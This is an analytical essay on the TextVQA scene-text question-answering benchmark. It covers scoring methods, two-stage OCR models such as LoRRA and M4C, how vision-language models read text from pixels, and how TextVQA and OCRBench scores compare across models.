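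The results support a more cautious conclusion. The judge lowered one model's score and raised the other's, so the gap between them grew from about 1 point under fuzzy matching to 6.4 under the judge. (The 13B model's fuzzy score must be about 72.8 for the stated difference to be right. The table prints 71.7, apparently copied from the 8B model's row.) The paper's sample prompt for the judge is also inconsistent. It allows a 5% error in numerical answers, but one of its worked examples marks "2019" incorrect when the reference is "2011", a difference of 0.4%.

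By 2026 some researchers had replaced exact matching on TextVQA. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, a paper on small models for phones, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) use the model Qwen3.6-27B to judge answers on TextVQA and four other benchmarks. They argue that exact matching mixes up how well a model reads with how well it follows formatting instructions, and that this is unfair to small models, which vary widely in how closely they keep to a format.

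Their paper also reports that using the judge raised the TextVQA scores of all five models by between 8.1 and 10.7 points. The training method that the paper proposes raised its main model's score by only 4.8 points, from 74.5 to 79.3. Comparing a judged score from this paper with an exact-match score from another would therefore show a difference caused by the scoring method, not the models.

Some of the increase probably comes from partial credit. Under VQA accuracy, a correct answer that only two workers worded in the same way earns 0.6, while a judge that answers "correct" or "incorrect" would give it 1. Differences in format, such as "12 percent" for "12%", account for more of the increase. It is still unclear how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

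Hashmi and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the judge by rescoring their main model and its strongest rival with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-chat. The main model scored 78.2 on TextVQA under one and 80.2 under the other, and it beat the rival under both of these judges and the original one. The ranking is therefore fairly safe, although a lead of 0.5 to 1.1 points is small. But comparing the judges won't reveal whether all three are lenient in the same way. The same limitation applies to *Faithful GRPO* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning, which found almost perfect agreement between a small judge and GPT-5 (a Cohen's kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.997).

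Comparisons with people are more informative. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in vision-language models, found that its judge agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 93.6% of 484 items. It also found that the judge was too lenient on answers of one to three words, the length of most TextVQA answers, and corrected for this. If a judge disagreed with people at the same rate on TextVQA, it would differ from them on 320 of the 5,000 validation questions. Unless the errors in the two directions cancelled out, they could easily outweigh the gap between two good models.

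*CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, compared several automatic measures with human ratings. For questions about images, model judges agreed most closely with the human ratings, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement). The reported range for simple string overlap is the same, so the advantage can't be large.

A language-model judge is useful for recognizing when two phrases mean the same thing. But the right answer on TextVQA is often a particular string of characters, and a judge that compares meanings may accept a misreading. It could accept "crayol" as a typo, or "simon ciancy" as close enough to "simon clancy". The risk seems greatest when a model answers from its word prior, giving a likely word instead of the printed one, because the judge is a language model too. If the reference is "MMOTEL" and the answer is "MOTEL", the judge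 may well treat the odd spelling as a mistake in the reference.

More precise instructions for the judge would help in some cases. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) tells its judge to accept synonyms for words but to require an exact match for numbers. This rule would catch errors in prices and dates, and perhaps number plates, but not misspelt words. A direct test of the judge would be to change one character in each of a set of correct answers and count how many it still accepts. For now, the most useful practice is to report the exact-match score next to the judged one, as Hashmi and colleagues do by listing the difference for each model.

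### Validation or test?

Papers often quote a TextVQA score without saying whether it comes from the validation set or the test set. Singh and colleagues' best model scored 26.56% on the validation set and 27.63% on the test set, and the human score differs by 1.78 points between the two. Competing models' scores often differ by no more than this, so comparing a validation score with a test score is unreliable.

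The number of questions can indicate whether a score comes from the validation set or the test set. Tong and colleagues list TextVQA among their "test sets" with 5,000 items, which is the size of the validation set. The use of a judge is also a clue, because a judge needs the reference answers and the organisers withhold those for the test set. A judged score therefore almost certainly comes from the validation set, unless the organisers ran the judge themselves.

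Validation scores also have their own weakness, because the photographs come from the training portion of Open Images, which developers use freely. Tong and colleagues searched their 10-million-item training collection for copies of benchmark images and found matches for 1,122 of the 5,000 TextVQA items, or 22%. They point out that a matching image does not imply a matching question. But a model that has trained on a photograph may have learned some of its text from another question or a caption, so a correct answer about that photograph is weaker evidence that the model can read a sign it has never seen.

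## Answering with a separate OCR system

The first systems for TextVQA worked in two stages. An OCR system listed the words in the photograph, and a second model answered the question from that list and the picture. This design led the benchmark from 2019 to about 2021, and vision-language models have since replaced it. The older systems are still informative because their two stages can fail separately. When a system gives a wrong answer, a researcher can check whether the right word was on the list.

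### LoRRA

Singh and colleagues called their model LoRRA, for "Look, Read, Reason & Answer". They built it on Pythia, a question-answering model whose earlier version had won the 2018 VQA Challenge. LoRRA reaches an answer in four steps.

1. It encodes the question. The model looks up a vector for each word, and a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one word at a time, combines them into a single question vector, f_Q(q).
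2. It attends to regions of the image. An object detector proposes regions, and the model represents each one as a vector. An attention mechanism uses the question vector to give each region a weight, then takes the weighted average, so a question about a plane's tail should draw mostly on the tail. Multiplying this average by the question vector, element by element, gives f_VQA(v, q), where v is the image.
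3. It attends to the OCR tokens. The OCR system, Rosetta, returns M words, s. A tool called FastText gives each word a vector, including words that the model has never met. The model then weights, averages and multiplies as before, with separate parameters, to get f_OCR(s, q). Averaging loses the order of the words, so the model also keeps the list of weights.
4. It chooses an answer. A small network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) takes both results and computes a probability for each of N + M candidates, which are N fixed answers from the training data and the M words from the image.

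The whole calculation is

f_LoRRA(v, s, q) = f_MLP([f_VQA(v, q) ; f_OCR(s, q)])

where the semicolon means that the two vectors are joined end to end. In the best version N was 3,996, the number of answers that appear at least twice in the training set, and M was at most 50. If the most probable candidate is one of the M words, the model copies that word as its answer. This copy mechanism allows it to answer with a name or number that never occurred in training. Some words, such as "stop", can be both on the fixed list and in the image. The model therefore computes each candidate's probability independently, and training does not penalise it for choosing either source.

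LoRRA can copy only one OCR token per answer. If Rosetta reads a number plate as two tokens, "cu58" and "ckk", the model can give only part of the plate. Singh and colleagues found that 8.9% of TextVQA questions can be answered only by combining several tokens, and left this problem to later work.

To see what each part contributed, they trained versions of the model with some parts missing. These are the scores on the validation set:

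| Version | Possible answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image and question only | 8,000 fixed answers | 13.04 |
| OCR tokens added as input | 8,000 fixed answers | 18.35 |
| OCR tokens added as input | OCR tokens only | 20.06 |
| Full LoRRA | 8,000 fixed answers and OCR tokens | 26.23 |
| Full LoRRA | 3,996 fixed answers and OCR tokens | 26.56 |

Pythia, the version without OCR, scored 68.71% on VQA 2.0 but only 13.04% on TextVQA, not far above the 8.09% of a version that saw only the question. Giving Pythia the OCR tokens added 5.3 points, even though it still had to answer from its fixed list. A word in the image can point to an answer on the list, as "jet" does in the aeroplane photograph. The copying version, which had no fixed answers, did slightly better, and combining both sources added at least another six points. The two sources therefore seem to suit different questions, with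 copying better for names and numbers and the list better for answers such as "yes" that seldom appear in the picture.

Singh and colleagues also attached the same parts to BAN, another leading model, and its score rose from 12.30% to 18.41%, so the gain did not depend on Pythia.

### M4C and answers of several words

Later the same year, *Iterative Answer Prediction with Pointer-Augmented Multimodal Transformers for TextVQA* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced M4C (Multimodal Multi-Copy Mesh), a model that was not limited to one-word answers.

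M4C turns every question word, detected object and OCR token into a vector of the same length and passes them all to a transformer, a network in which each item can use information from every other item. For the question "What number is on the middle bike?", the token "30" can use information from the bike it appears on and from the words "middle bike". LoRRA compared the question with the objects and with the tokens separately, and combined the results only in its final network.

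M4C also uses more information about each token than LoRRA, which used only the FastText vector. That vector mostly reflects a word's meaning. M4C adds the token's position, its appearance (such as font and colour), and the characters it contains. The characters help when the OCR system makes a small mistake, because "crayol" and "crayola" share most of their letters.

The model then builds its answer one word at a time. At step t the transformer produces a vector zₜ, and the model uses it to score every candidate for the next word:

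score of fixed word i = wᵢ · zₜ + cᵢ

score of OCR token j = (A uⱼ + a) · (B zₜ + b)

Here uⱼ is the transformer's output vector for token j, and wᵢ, cᵢ, A, a, B and b are learned parameters. The dot means multiplying two vectors element by element and adding the results. The fixed list contains the 5,000 most frequent words in the training answers. At each step, the model takes the highest-scoring candidate from either group and feeds it back in as input for the next step, until it chooses a marker that ends the answer or has taken 12 steps. For the number plate, it can copy "cu58", then "ckk", then stop. It can also combine the two sources, as in Hu and colleagues' example "McDonald's burger", where the brand is copied from the image and "burger" comes from the list.

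M4C scores OCR tokens with a pointer network, which computes each token's score from that token's own vector, so its answer doesn't depend on the order in which Rosetta returns the words. LoRRA's answer could depend on that order because its final network had a numbered slot for each position in the OCR list.

M4C scored 39.40% on the validation set, 12.8 points more than LoRRA. Hu and colleagues added its parts one at a time, so their results show where the gain came from:

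- The shared transformer added 3.0 points.
- A pretrained language model for encoding the question added 0.6.
- An English-only version of Rosetta, in place of the multilingual one, added 1.1.
- The extra information about each token added 4.4.
- Building the answer word by word added 3.7.

Removing the one-word limit thus accounted for less than a third of the improvement. It mattered much more on OCR-VQA, where many answers are book titles and authors' names, and raised the validation score there from 46.3% to 63.5%.

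Hu and colleagues found that OCR failure was a major cause of M4C's remaining errors, though they did not count the cases. In one example, the question "what is the time?" was asked about a photograph of a watch, but the OCR system did not detect the digits. M4C answered "3:44", while the workers' answers included 5:40, 5:41 and 5:42. The model probably took a plausible time from its fixed list.

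### TAP and pretraining on scene text

LoRRA and M4C learned only from whether their final answers were right. In *TAP*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2020) argued that this signal teaches a model too little about how the words, the objects and the question relate. They kept M4C's architecture and added text-aware pretraining, in which the model trains on three simpler tasks before it sees any answers.

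- **Masked words.** The input text consists of the question, the names of the detected objects and the OCR words. The program hides 15% of these words, and the model has to recover them.
- **Matching.** Half of the time, the program replaces one of the three kinds of text with text from a different image. The model has to detect whether this has happened.
- **Relative position.** The model receives one object and one piece of scene text and has to predict whether the text is on the object.

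To test pretraining fairly, Yang and colleagues trained an M4C baseline on the same data for the same total number of steps, but trained it to predict answers throughout. Pretraining raised the validation score from 39.55% to 44.06% with Rosetta as the OCR system, and from 44.50% to 49.91% with Microsoft's commercial OCR system.

The word-masking and matching tasks helped much more when their text included the OCR words. Yang and colleagues found that the two tasks raised the score from 44.50% to 49.01% with the OCR words, but only to 44.63% without them. They argue that few words in a question refer to text in the image, so without the OCR words a model can solve both tasks while mostly ignoring that text.

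The tasks do not need questions and answers, so the model can be trained on ordinary captioned pictures. Yang and colleagues ran Microsoft's OCR system over a large caption dataset and kept 1.367 million images that contained usable text. Pretraining a larger version of the model on these images, along with TextVQA and two related datasets, brought the score to 54.71% on the validation set and 53.97% on the test set.

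In these results, replacing the Rosetta OCR system with Microsoft's raised the baseline by about 5 points, roughly as much as pretraining did.

### Upper bounds

In 2019, Singh and colleagues calculated upper bounds to estimate how much these models could have improved without better OCR. An upper bound is the best score possible for a system that can only choose from a given set of answers. To compute it, a program counts a question as answered correctly whenever the right answer is in the set.

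The upper bound on validation accuracy was 37.12% using only Rosetta's tokens, in combinations of up to four, 48.46% using only the 8,000 most frequent training answers, and 67.56% using both. LoRRA scored 26.56%, 41 points below the combined bound. Singh and colleagues took this gap as the room for improvement with the existing OCR tokens and answer list.

The gap between LoRRA's accuracy and the upper bound overstates how many errors come from bad choices, for two reasons. The bound allows answers of several tokens, but LoRRA can copy only one. The bound also counts any answer on the fixed list, even if the OCR system missed that word in the image. Suppose Rosetta fails to read "crayola" on a box of crayons. The word is probably on the list, so the question counts as answerable and any failure looks like a poor choice, even though the model would have had to recognise the brand from the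 look of the box or guess it.

A better estimate requires knowing what text the images contain. Singh, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *TextOCR*, had annotators mark and transcribe the words in TextVQA's images, a total of 903,069, or about 32 per image. They then recalculated the bounds for three sources of text: the English-only Rosetta, a newer OCR system called Mask TextSpotter v3 that they trained on their annotations, and the human transcription.

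| Possible answers | Rosetta (%) | Mask TextSpotter v3 (%) | Human transcription (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the image | 44.98 | 53.34 | 66.90 |
| M4C's list of 5,000 words | 59.02 | 59.02 | 59.02 |
| Both | 79.72 | 80.64 | 87.22 |

These bounds are not comparable with those from 2019, because the new calculation allows an answer to combine any number of words, as M4C can. That difference and the change to the English-only version of Rosetta explain why the bound for Rosetta's words alone rose from 37.12% to 44.98%.

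By the 2021 calculation, a model that can only copy the words Rosetta read in the image misses at least 55 points of credit. Almost 22 of those points are lost because Rosetta missed or misread text, which also helps to explain why 39% of answers contain none of the OCR tokens. The other 33 would be lost even with a human transcription, mostly because the answer isn't written in the picture or the workers worded it differently.

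With both sources and the human transcription, the bound is 87.22%, higher than the human score of 85.01%. The *TextOCR* paper presents this as a sign of the quality of its annotations. More likely, the bound exceeds the human score because it assumes the most common wording every time.

In *Watching the News*, Jahagirdar, Mathew and colleagues (2022) used the same method to calculate bounds for questions about text in news videos. For more than half of the questions, the answer appears in the OCR text of the single frame that the question was about. The model still has to find that frame, a problem that does not arise with a single photograph.

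### Giving the models perfect text

*Structured Multimodal Attentions for TextVQA* tested how much real models would gain from better text by changing only the OCR system. The paper's own model, SMA, links objects and OCR tokens in a graph so that it can follow relations such as "the number on the bike", and it builds answers the same way M4C does. SMA won the TextVQA Challenge in 2020.

The team tested LoRRA, M4C and SMA with text from four sources: the two versions of Rosetta, a stronger system called SBD-Trans, and a transcription they paid online workers to make. They also measured each OCR system's recall, the share of the transcribed words that it found and read correctly.

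| Source of text | Recall (%) | LoRRA (%) | M4C (%) | SMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta, multilingual | 19.6 | 26.56 | 37.06 | 37.74 |
| Rosetta, English-only | 19.7 | 29.35 | 39.40 | 40.39 |
| SBD-Trans | 46.8 | 29.73 | 40.24 | 43.74 |
| Human transcription | 100 (by definition) | 35.07 | 47.91 | 50.07 |

Every model improved at every step, but the gains did not closely follow recall. The two versions of Rosetta have almost the same recall, yet changing from one to the other added between 2.3 and 2.8 points. Hu and colleagues had credited the English-only version with higher recall, which this measurement does not support. That version did have higher precision, the share of its output that was correct, at 51% against 48%. SBD-Trans found more than twice as many words as Rosetta, but M4C gained less than a point from it. Many of the extra words were probably small or in the background,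 which few questions are about. This would also explain how Rosetta could find only a fifth of the words and still support a bound of 45%.

Compared with the English-only Rosetta, the human transcription raised LoRRA's score by 5.7 points, M4C's by 8.5 and SMA's by 9.7. The paper takes SMA's larger gain as evidence of better reasoning. That may be right, but SMA, unlike the other two, also receives a visual description of each word from a text recognition network, so the models differ in more than how they reason.

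### How much of the failure was reading

With the English-only Rosetta, M4C scored 45.6 points below humans. Perfect text closed 8.5 points of that gap, or about 19%. It closed 22% of the gap for SMA and 10% for LoRRA. *TextOCR* reports a similar experiment with PixelM4C, which combines M4C with Mask TextSpotter v3. Using the human transcription raised its score from 42.12% to 48.04%, closing 14% of its gap to the human score.

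These percentages count only the questions where bad text was the sole obstacle. If the OCR system misread a sign but the model would have chosen the wrong sign anyway, perfect text does not change the score. The upper bounds give an idea of how common this was. In the SMA team's calculation, the human transcription raised the bound for copied answers from 44.98% to 68.81%, a gain of 23.8 points. The *TextOCR* transcription, made separately, gave a similar bound of 66.90%. M4C's actual score rose by only about a third of the 23.8 points. For M4C, then, reading errors alone caused about 9 points of the 46-point gap, and they were involved in perhaps 24.

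Most of the failure therefore came after the reading stage, when the model had to choose among the words or infer something from them. TAP's score of 54.71% with an imperfect commercial OCR system supports this conclusion, because none of the three models scored as high even with a perfect transcription. TAP's advantage came from better training, more data and a larger network.

The same comparison suggests that OCR systems improved quickly. By 2020, the M4C baseline scored 44.50% with Microsoft's system, more than halfway from its score with Rosetta to the 47.91% that M4C reached with human transcription. The baseline trained for longer than the original M4C, but the comparison is reasonable because the two scored almost the same with Rosetta.

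Keeping the two stages separate also had a weakness that supplying perfect text could not reveal. The OCR system normally received no feedback from wrong answers, so it could not learn which words mattered for the questions. PixelM4C was meant to fix this by connecting the stages so that they could be trained together. But Singh and colleagues left the OCR part unchanged during training because adjusting it lowered the TextVQA score. They suspected that the two parts' training signals were incompatible, since the OCR system learns from single characters and M4C from whole words.

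### A recent test on Vietnamese signs

Two-stage systems are still used for languages with fewer resources. Nguyen, Dang and Nguyen (2025), in *Towards Signboard-Oriented Visual Question Answering*, introduced ViSignVQA, a set of 25,573 questions about 10,762 photographs of Vietnamese signboards. They adapted four existing models to Vietnamese and gave each one text from the OCR system SwinTextSpotter. Their main measure was F1, which gives partial credit when a model's answer shares words with the reference answer.

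They divided the test questions into five groups by the share of the answer's words that the OCR system had found. F1 generally rose with this share and was much lower when the system had found less than a quarter of the words. For two of the models, F1 peaked when the system had found 75–100% of the words and fell slightly when it had found all of them. Exact-match accuracy fell, recovered and fell again before rising sharply in the group where the system had found every word.

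Even in that group, no model reached an F1 of 0.6 or an exact-match score of 0.2. Answers in ViSignVQA are typically three to six words long, so a model can fail an exact match through wording alone. Wording is a weaker explanation for the low F1, which suggests that choosing the right words remains difficult even when they are all available.

Comparing groups of questions can't prove that missing text caused the lower scores. Where the OCR system found few of the answer's words, the photograph may have been poor, or the answer may not have been on the sign. Nguyen and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing the OCR text, which cut the F1 of one model, PreSTU, from 50.37% to 24.05%. (They report that OCR text improved the score by nearly 209%, but the improvement is 109%.) Another model, SaL, lost only 4.9 points without OCR text and 20 without image features, so dependence on OCR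 varies a good deal between models.

### What replaced the two-stage design

Most current systems are vision-language models that read directly from the pixels. Nguyen and colleagues tested one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, giving it only the photograph, the question and a short instruction. Without training on their dataset, it scored an F1 of 46.76%, close to the 50.37% of PreSTU, which was trained on it. The paper also reports an "accuracy" of 70.48% for Gemini and 40.85% for PreSTU, but it defines this measure only for a group of models that vote on an answer, so it is unclear how it scored the single models.

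Some systems still use separate OCR as an aid. The best system in the same comparison, a group of cooperating GPT-4 agents, also received text from SwinTextSpotter, and the TextVQA prompt for Cambrian-1 included a list of OCR tokens.

Reading directly from the pixels makes a model's errors harder to trace. When M4C copies a token, it reproduces exactly the characters the OCR system returned. Unless the OCR system has already changed "MMOTEL" to "motel", M4C can make that change only by taking "motel" from its fixed vocabulary. A researcher can check the OCR system's token list to see where the error arose. A vision-language model produces no such list, and the network that writes its answer has also learned which words are common.

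## Reading directly from the image

Singh and colleagues thought it "hopelessly implausible" that a single network without specialised parts would learn to find text, recognise it and reason about it if it learned only from whether its final answer was right. Vision-language models now answer TextVQA questions from the pixels alone, and the best score about three times as high as LoRRA did. Their developers trained them differently. They joined an image network to a language model after each had already trained on a very large amount of data, then trained the combination on millions of pictures paired with the text in them.

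### From patches to an answer

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba with the usual encoder, projector (here called a merger) and language model. For the photograph of the number plate "cu58 ckk", the calculation would go roughly like this:

1. The program cuts the photograph into small square patches, and the encoder turns each patch into a vector. Over many layers, each vector takes in information from the others, so a patch with the lower half of the "5" can draw on the patch above it.
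2. The merger, a small two-layer network, combines each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring vectors into one visual token, with the length that the language model expects.
3. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question. Each visual token carries its horizontal and vertical position, which matters for questions such as the one about the middle bike.
4. As it writes each piece of the answer, the language model weighs all the visual tokens and the words so far. If it has learned to read, the tokens that cover the plate get high weights.

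Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, without adding any visual tokens. Early encoder layers hold simpler, less abstract features than late ones, so this gives the language model some of the fine detail that the last layer may have lost.

M4C had to work with whatever text Rosetta had extracted from the image. In Qwen3-VL, the question can affect which part of the image the language model uses, and the model recognises text and chooses which text to use in the same process.

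### How the models learned to read

Some reading ability seems to have come from ordinary captions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *OCRBench*, tested 14 vision-language models on reading tasks and found that several recognised printed words fairly well. They suggest, but did not test, that this is because the web pictures used to train the encoders include some whose captions repeat the writing in the image, such as a shop front captioned with the shop's name.

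This is the closest thing to the emergence that Singh and colleagues doubted, but the ability was limited. One of the models, BLIP2, recognised 79.1% of the words in a standard set of single-word images, compared with 96.6% for the best specialised system. It scored only 23.5% on TextVQA.

Developers then began to train models directly to read text in images. Google's PaLI, from 2022, was trained to reproduce the text that an OCR system had extracted from web images. Qwen3-VL's developers did the same on a large scale. They collected 30 million OCR samples, which specialised OCR models labelled without human annotation, and an earlier Qwen model refined the labels. They also made about 30 million synthetic samples in 29 further languages, and added over a million real multilingual images and 7 million documents.

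They first trained only the merger, using captions, pictures of well-known things and OCR data, and kept the encoder and the language model fixed. They then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens.

OCR systems therefore still have a role, but in training models rather than in answering questions. LoRRA needed Rosetta's output every time it answered a question, whereas Qwen3-VL needed OCR output only as training data. Singh and colleagues' narrower claim, that a model would not learn to read just from whether its answers were correct, may well be right, since the developers of these models did not rely on that signal alone.

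A model trained on OCR output may also learn the OCR system's mistakes. If the system tends to correct odd spellings, the model may learn to correct them too.

### Why resolution matters

Many early vision-language models shrank every photograph to a small fixed size. An encoder that cuts a 336-pixel square into 14-pixel patches has 336 / 14 = 24 patches per side, or 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens.

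Suppose the photograph is 1,024 pixels wide and the number plate takes up 60 of them. Shrinking the photograph to 336 pixels wide reduces the plate to 60 × 336 / 1,024, or about 20 pixels. Its seven characters each get less than 3 pixels of that width. A British plate is nearly five times as wide as it is high, so the characters would be about 4 pixels tall. Nobody could read characters that small, and training the model would not help, because shrinking the photograph removes the detail before the encoder receives it.

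One solution is tiling, in which the program resizes the photograph to a larger size than the encoder accepts, cuts it into tiles that fit, and encodes each tile separately, usually along with a small version of the whole picture. Tong and colleagues give the example of LLaVA-NeXT, which uses 2,880 visual tokens for a 672-pixel image, with 576 for each of four tiles and 576 for the overview. At this size, the plate is 39 pixels wide, or about 5.6 pixels per character.

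Another solution is native-resolution input, which Qwen3-VL uses. The encoder accepts images of different sizes and produces more tokens for larger ones. If the patches are 14 pixels wide and the merger combines them 2 × 2, each token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so a photograph of 1,024 × 768 pixels needs about 1,000 tokens. The plate keeps its full width of 60 pixels, or nearly 9 per character.

Both solutions are expensive because doubling the width and height of an image quadruples the number of tokens. Hashmi and colleagues measured the cost on phones. Their small model, VisionPsy-Nano, uses 64 tokens for each 512-pixel tile and 64 for the overview:

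tokens = 64 × (1 + number of tiles)

By default, the program enlarges every image until its longer side is 2,048 pixels. This adds no detail, but it turns a 512-pixel square into 16 tiles and 1,088 tokens. On a Google Pixel 9 phone, a model with this design takes 138 seconds to produce the first word of its answer. A second version of VisionPsy-Nano, which keeps images close to their original size, uses 64 tokens for the same picture and takes 6.1 seconds.

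The faster version scored 75.6 on TextVQA and the slower one scored 79.3, with a language model judging the answers in both cases. The faster version did better on MME, a general test of perception, so having fewer tokens seems to hurt reading more than general perception. But it also did slightly better on questions about infographics, which contain a lot of text, so the pattern is not consistent.

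Some developers save tokens only in the parts of an image that need little detail. *InternVL3.5* (2025), a paper on another family of open models, describes a small network called a router that decides how much to compress each part. To train it, the researchers compared the model's loss (its training error) under heavy and light compression of the same part. Where heavy compression raised the loss by more than a threshold, the router learned to keep the detail. They trained it mainly on OCR and question-answering examples, which sometimes need high resolution. The router halved the number of visual tokens with almost no drop in performance.

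TextVQA has become a common check on such methods. *Focus-then-Context* (2026), a paper about discarding visual tokens, uses its validation set for this purpose.

The results in *OCRBench* support the arithmetic. BLIP2 took images of 224 × 224 pixels, while Monkey took 1,344 × 896, which is 24 times as many pixels. BLIP2 did better on pictures cropped around single words, scoring 71.2% against Monkey's 53.4%. A word that fills the picture does not need high resolution. On TextVQA, where the text is a small part of the scene, Monkey scored 64.3% and BLIP2 23.5%. On DocVQA, which has dense pages, Monkey scored 50.1% and BLIP2 3.2%. The models also differ in other ways, including their training data, but if Monkey were simply better at recognising letters, it should have done better on the cropped words too.

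### TextVQA scores from 2022 to 2026

Microsoft's GIT, from 2022, was among the first large models to answer TextVQA questions using an image encoder and a text decoder but no OCR system. In late 2023, Monkey scored 64.3%, still well below the 73.7% that Liu, Li and colleagues give for the best specialised system. The comparison is rough, because they counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer and left out questions with answers shorter than four characters.

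*InternVL3.5* lists TextVQA scores for about 45 models. This selection shows how the scores changed over time. The last column gives each model's score out of 1,000 on OCRBench, the test that Liu, Li and colleagues made.

| Model | Year | TextVQA, validation (%) | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 2023 | 78.0 | 645 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 74.1 | 788 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 78.8 | 754 |
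| GPT-4o | 2024 | 77.4 | 736 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 2024 | 85.5 | 877 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 65.1 | 717 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2025 | 84.9 | 864 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 83.5 | 885 |
| InternVL3-78B | 2025 | 84.3 | 906 |
| GLM-4.5V | 2025 | 72.0 | 872 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 2025 | 84.5 | 907 |

All the TextVQA scores are for the validation set, but they come from several sources, including a public leaderboard and other papers. The table does not give the prompts or show which included OCR tokens. This matters because scores for the same model can differ between sources. The table in *When Semantics Mislead Vision* gives GPT-4o 71.0 on the same set, 6.4 points lower than here, though the two tables almost agree on Qwen2.5-VL-3B (79.1 and 79.3). Differences of a few points between models from different developers therefore mean little.

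The best scores have stayed between about 83 and 86 since 2024, close to the human score of 85.01. Larger and newer models haven't done better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores higher than the version with ten times as many parameters, and InternVL3.5 scores lower than its predecessor, InternVL3, at several sizes. The InternVL3.5 researchers found similar results on general tests of image understanding. They think this is because performance is close to saturation and because their work on text and reasoning slightly harmed the model's understanding of images.

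A low TextVQA score does not necessarily mean that a model reads badly. GLM-4.5V scores 72.0 on TextVQA, below the 79.7 of a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters, but it beats that model on OCRBench (872 to 809) and scores 94.5 on DocVQA. OCRBench accepts any reply that contains the answer, so the most likely explanation is that GLM-4.5V phrases its answers in a way that TextVQA's matching rejects.

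Developers of small open models still report TextVQA scores in 2026. VisionPsy-Nano, which has 460 million parameters, scores 79.3, but a language model judged its answers, so the score is not comparable with GPT-4V's 78.0.

### What developers report instead

Leading laboratories seem to have moved away from TextVQA. The newest closed models in the InternVL3.5 table are from 2024. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers compare their models with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they ran GPT-5 on OCRBench themselves, but they give no TextVQA score for either. The abstract of the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* highlights tests of expert knowledge and visual mathematics. Qwen's official model cards for Qwen3.5, its 2026 generation, include OCRBench scores for reading.

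OCRBench has 1,000 questions in five groups: recognising words, answering questions about scene text, answering questions about documents, extracting particular items from forms and receipts, and transcribing handwritten formulas. Liu, Li and colleagues took the questions from 29 existing datasets, including TextVQA, then checked them by hand, corrected wrong answers and added other acceptable ones. This fixes some of the faults in TextVQA's reference answers.

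When the benchmark was published, Google's Gemini scored 659 and GPT-4V scored 645, partly because it refused to answer questions about 84 of the images. Gemini lost credit for rewriting "02/02/2018" as "2 February 2018", so even the looser scoring rule can reject a correct answer because of its format.

By August 2025, InternVL3.5's largest model had reached 907 on OCRBench and GPT-5 had scored 807. GPT-5's score is surprising because it led the same comparison in reasoning. Answer format probably explains part of GPT-4o's low TextVQA score, but it is a weaker explanation for GPT-5's result because OCRBench accepts longer replies. OpenAI's models may really have been somewhat worse at reading images than the best open ones.

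Scores on the first version of OCRBench are near 90, so researchers have moved on to OCRBench v2, which also tests whether a model can locate text and reason about it. It has 7,400 English samples in eight categories and 2,600 Chinese samples in five. The overall score for each language is the average of its category scores, so a small category counts as much as a large one. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives OvisOCR3, a model specialised for OCR, 88.8 out of 100 on the first version but only 65.9 for English and 61.3 for Chinese on the second. The report ranks OvisOCR3 first on all three among the models it compares, but InternVL3.5 had already scored 90.7 on the first version.

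Another common kind of test is document parsing, where the model converts a whole page into text, tables and formulas in the right order. OmniDocBench v1.6 has 1,651 PDF pages of ten types. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that its 0.8-billion-parameter model has an overall score of 96.58, the average of its text, formula and table scores.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), however, tested many of the same models on a new set of pages, and OvisOCR2 averaged only 69.45. On clean pages, its main weakness was formulas, where it scored 33.4. Its text error rose from under 9% on clean pages to nearly 24% on pages from real-world conditions. These are closer to the photographs in TextVQA, which can also be blurred, badly lit or at an angle.

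### Evidence that the models read

High scores on reading tests suggest that a model can read, but it could get part of its score by guessing. Experiments that change only how the text reaches the model give better evidence. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same question as typed text and as a picture of that text. A model that can read text in images should score about the same on both.

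The researchers took 1,500 questions, most of them multiple-choice, from existing benchmarks. For 1,000 of them, the model also gets a photograph or diagram, which is the same in both conditions. The other 500 are general knowledge questions with no photograph or diagram. The researchers rendered the text in different fonts and sizes, then used a model and human reviewers to check that it was accurate.

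They tested more than 30 models. The table shows the overall scores of some of them.

| Model | Question as text (%) | Question as image (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9 | 61.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 80.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.3 | 51.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6 | 75.5 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | −11.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 71.9 | 58.2 | −13.7 |
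| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.3 | 27.6 | −16.7 |
| NEO-9B | 59.5 | 28.5 | −31.0 |

The 500 questions without another image are the clearest test. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.0% of them correctly when they were given as text and 89.4% when they were given as images. The question prior can't explain this, because the question is in the picture, and a model that can't read it can't use it to guess the answer. NEO-9B fell from 69.2% to 28.6% on the same questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B from 48.8% to 24.0%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so these two models could probably read very little of the text.

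The test provides less evidence about the word prior, because most of the questions are ordinary prose, and a model that misreads a few letters can still work out the words from the rest of the sentence. The text is also much cleaner than scene text. GLM-4.1V-9B lost 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 points when the text was in small 9-point type and 9.2 points when it was in a font that imitates handwriting.

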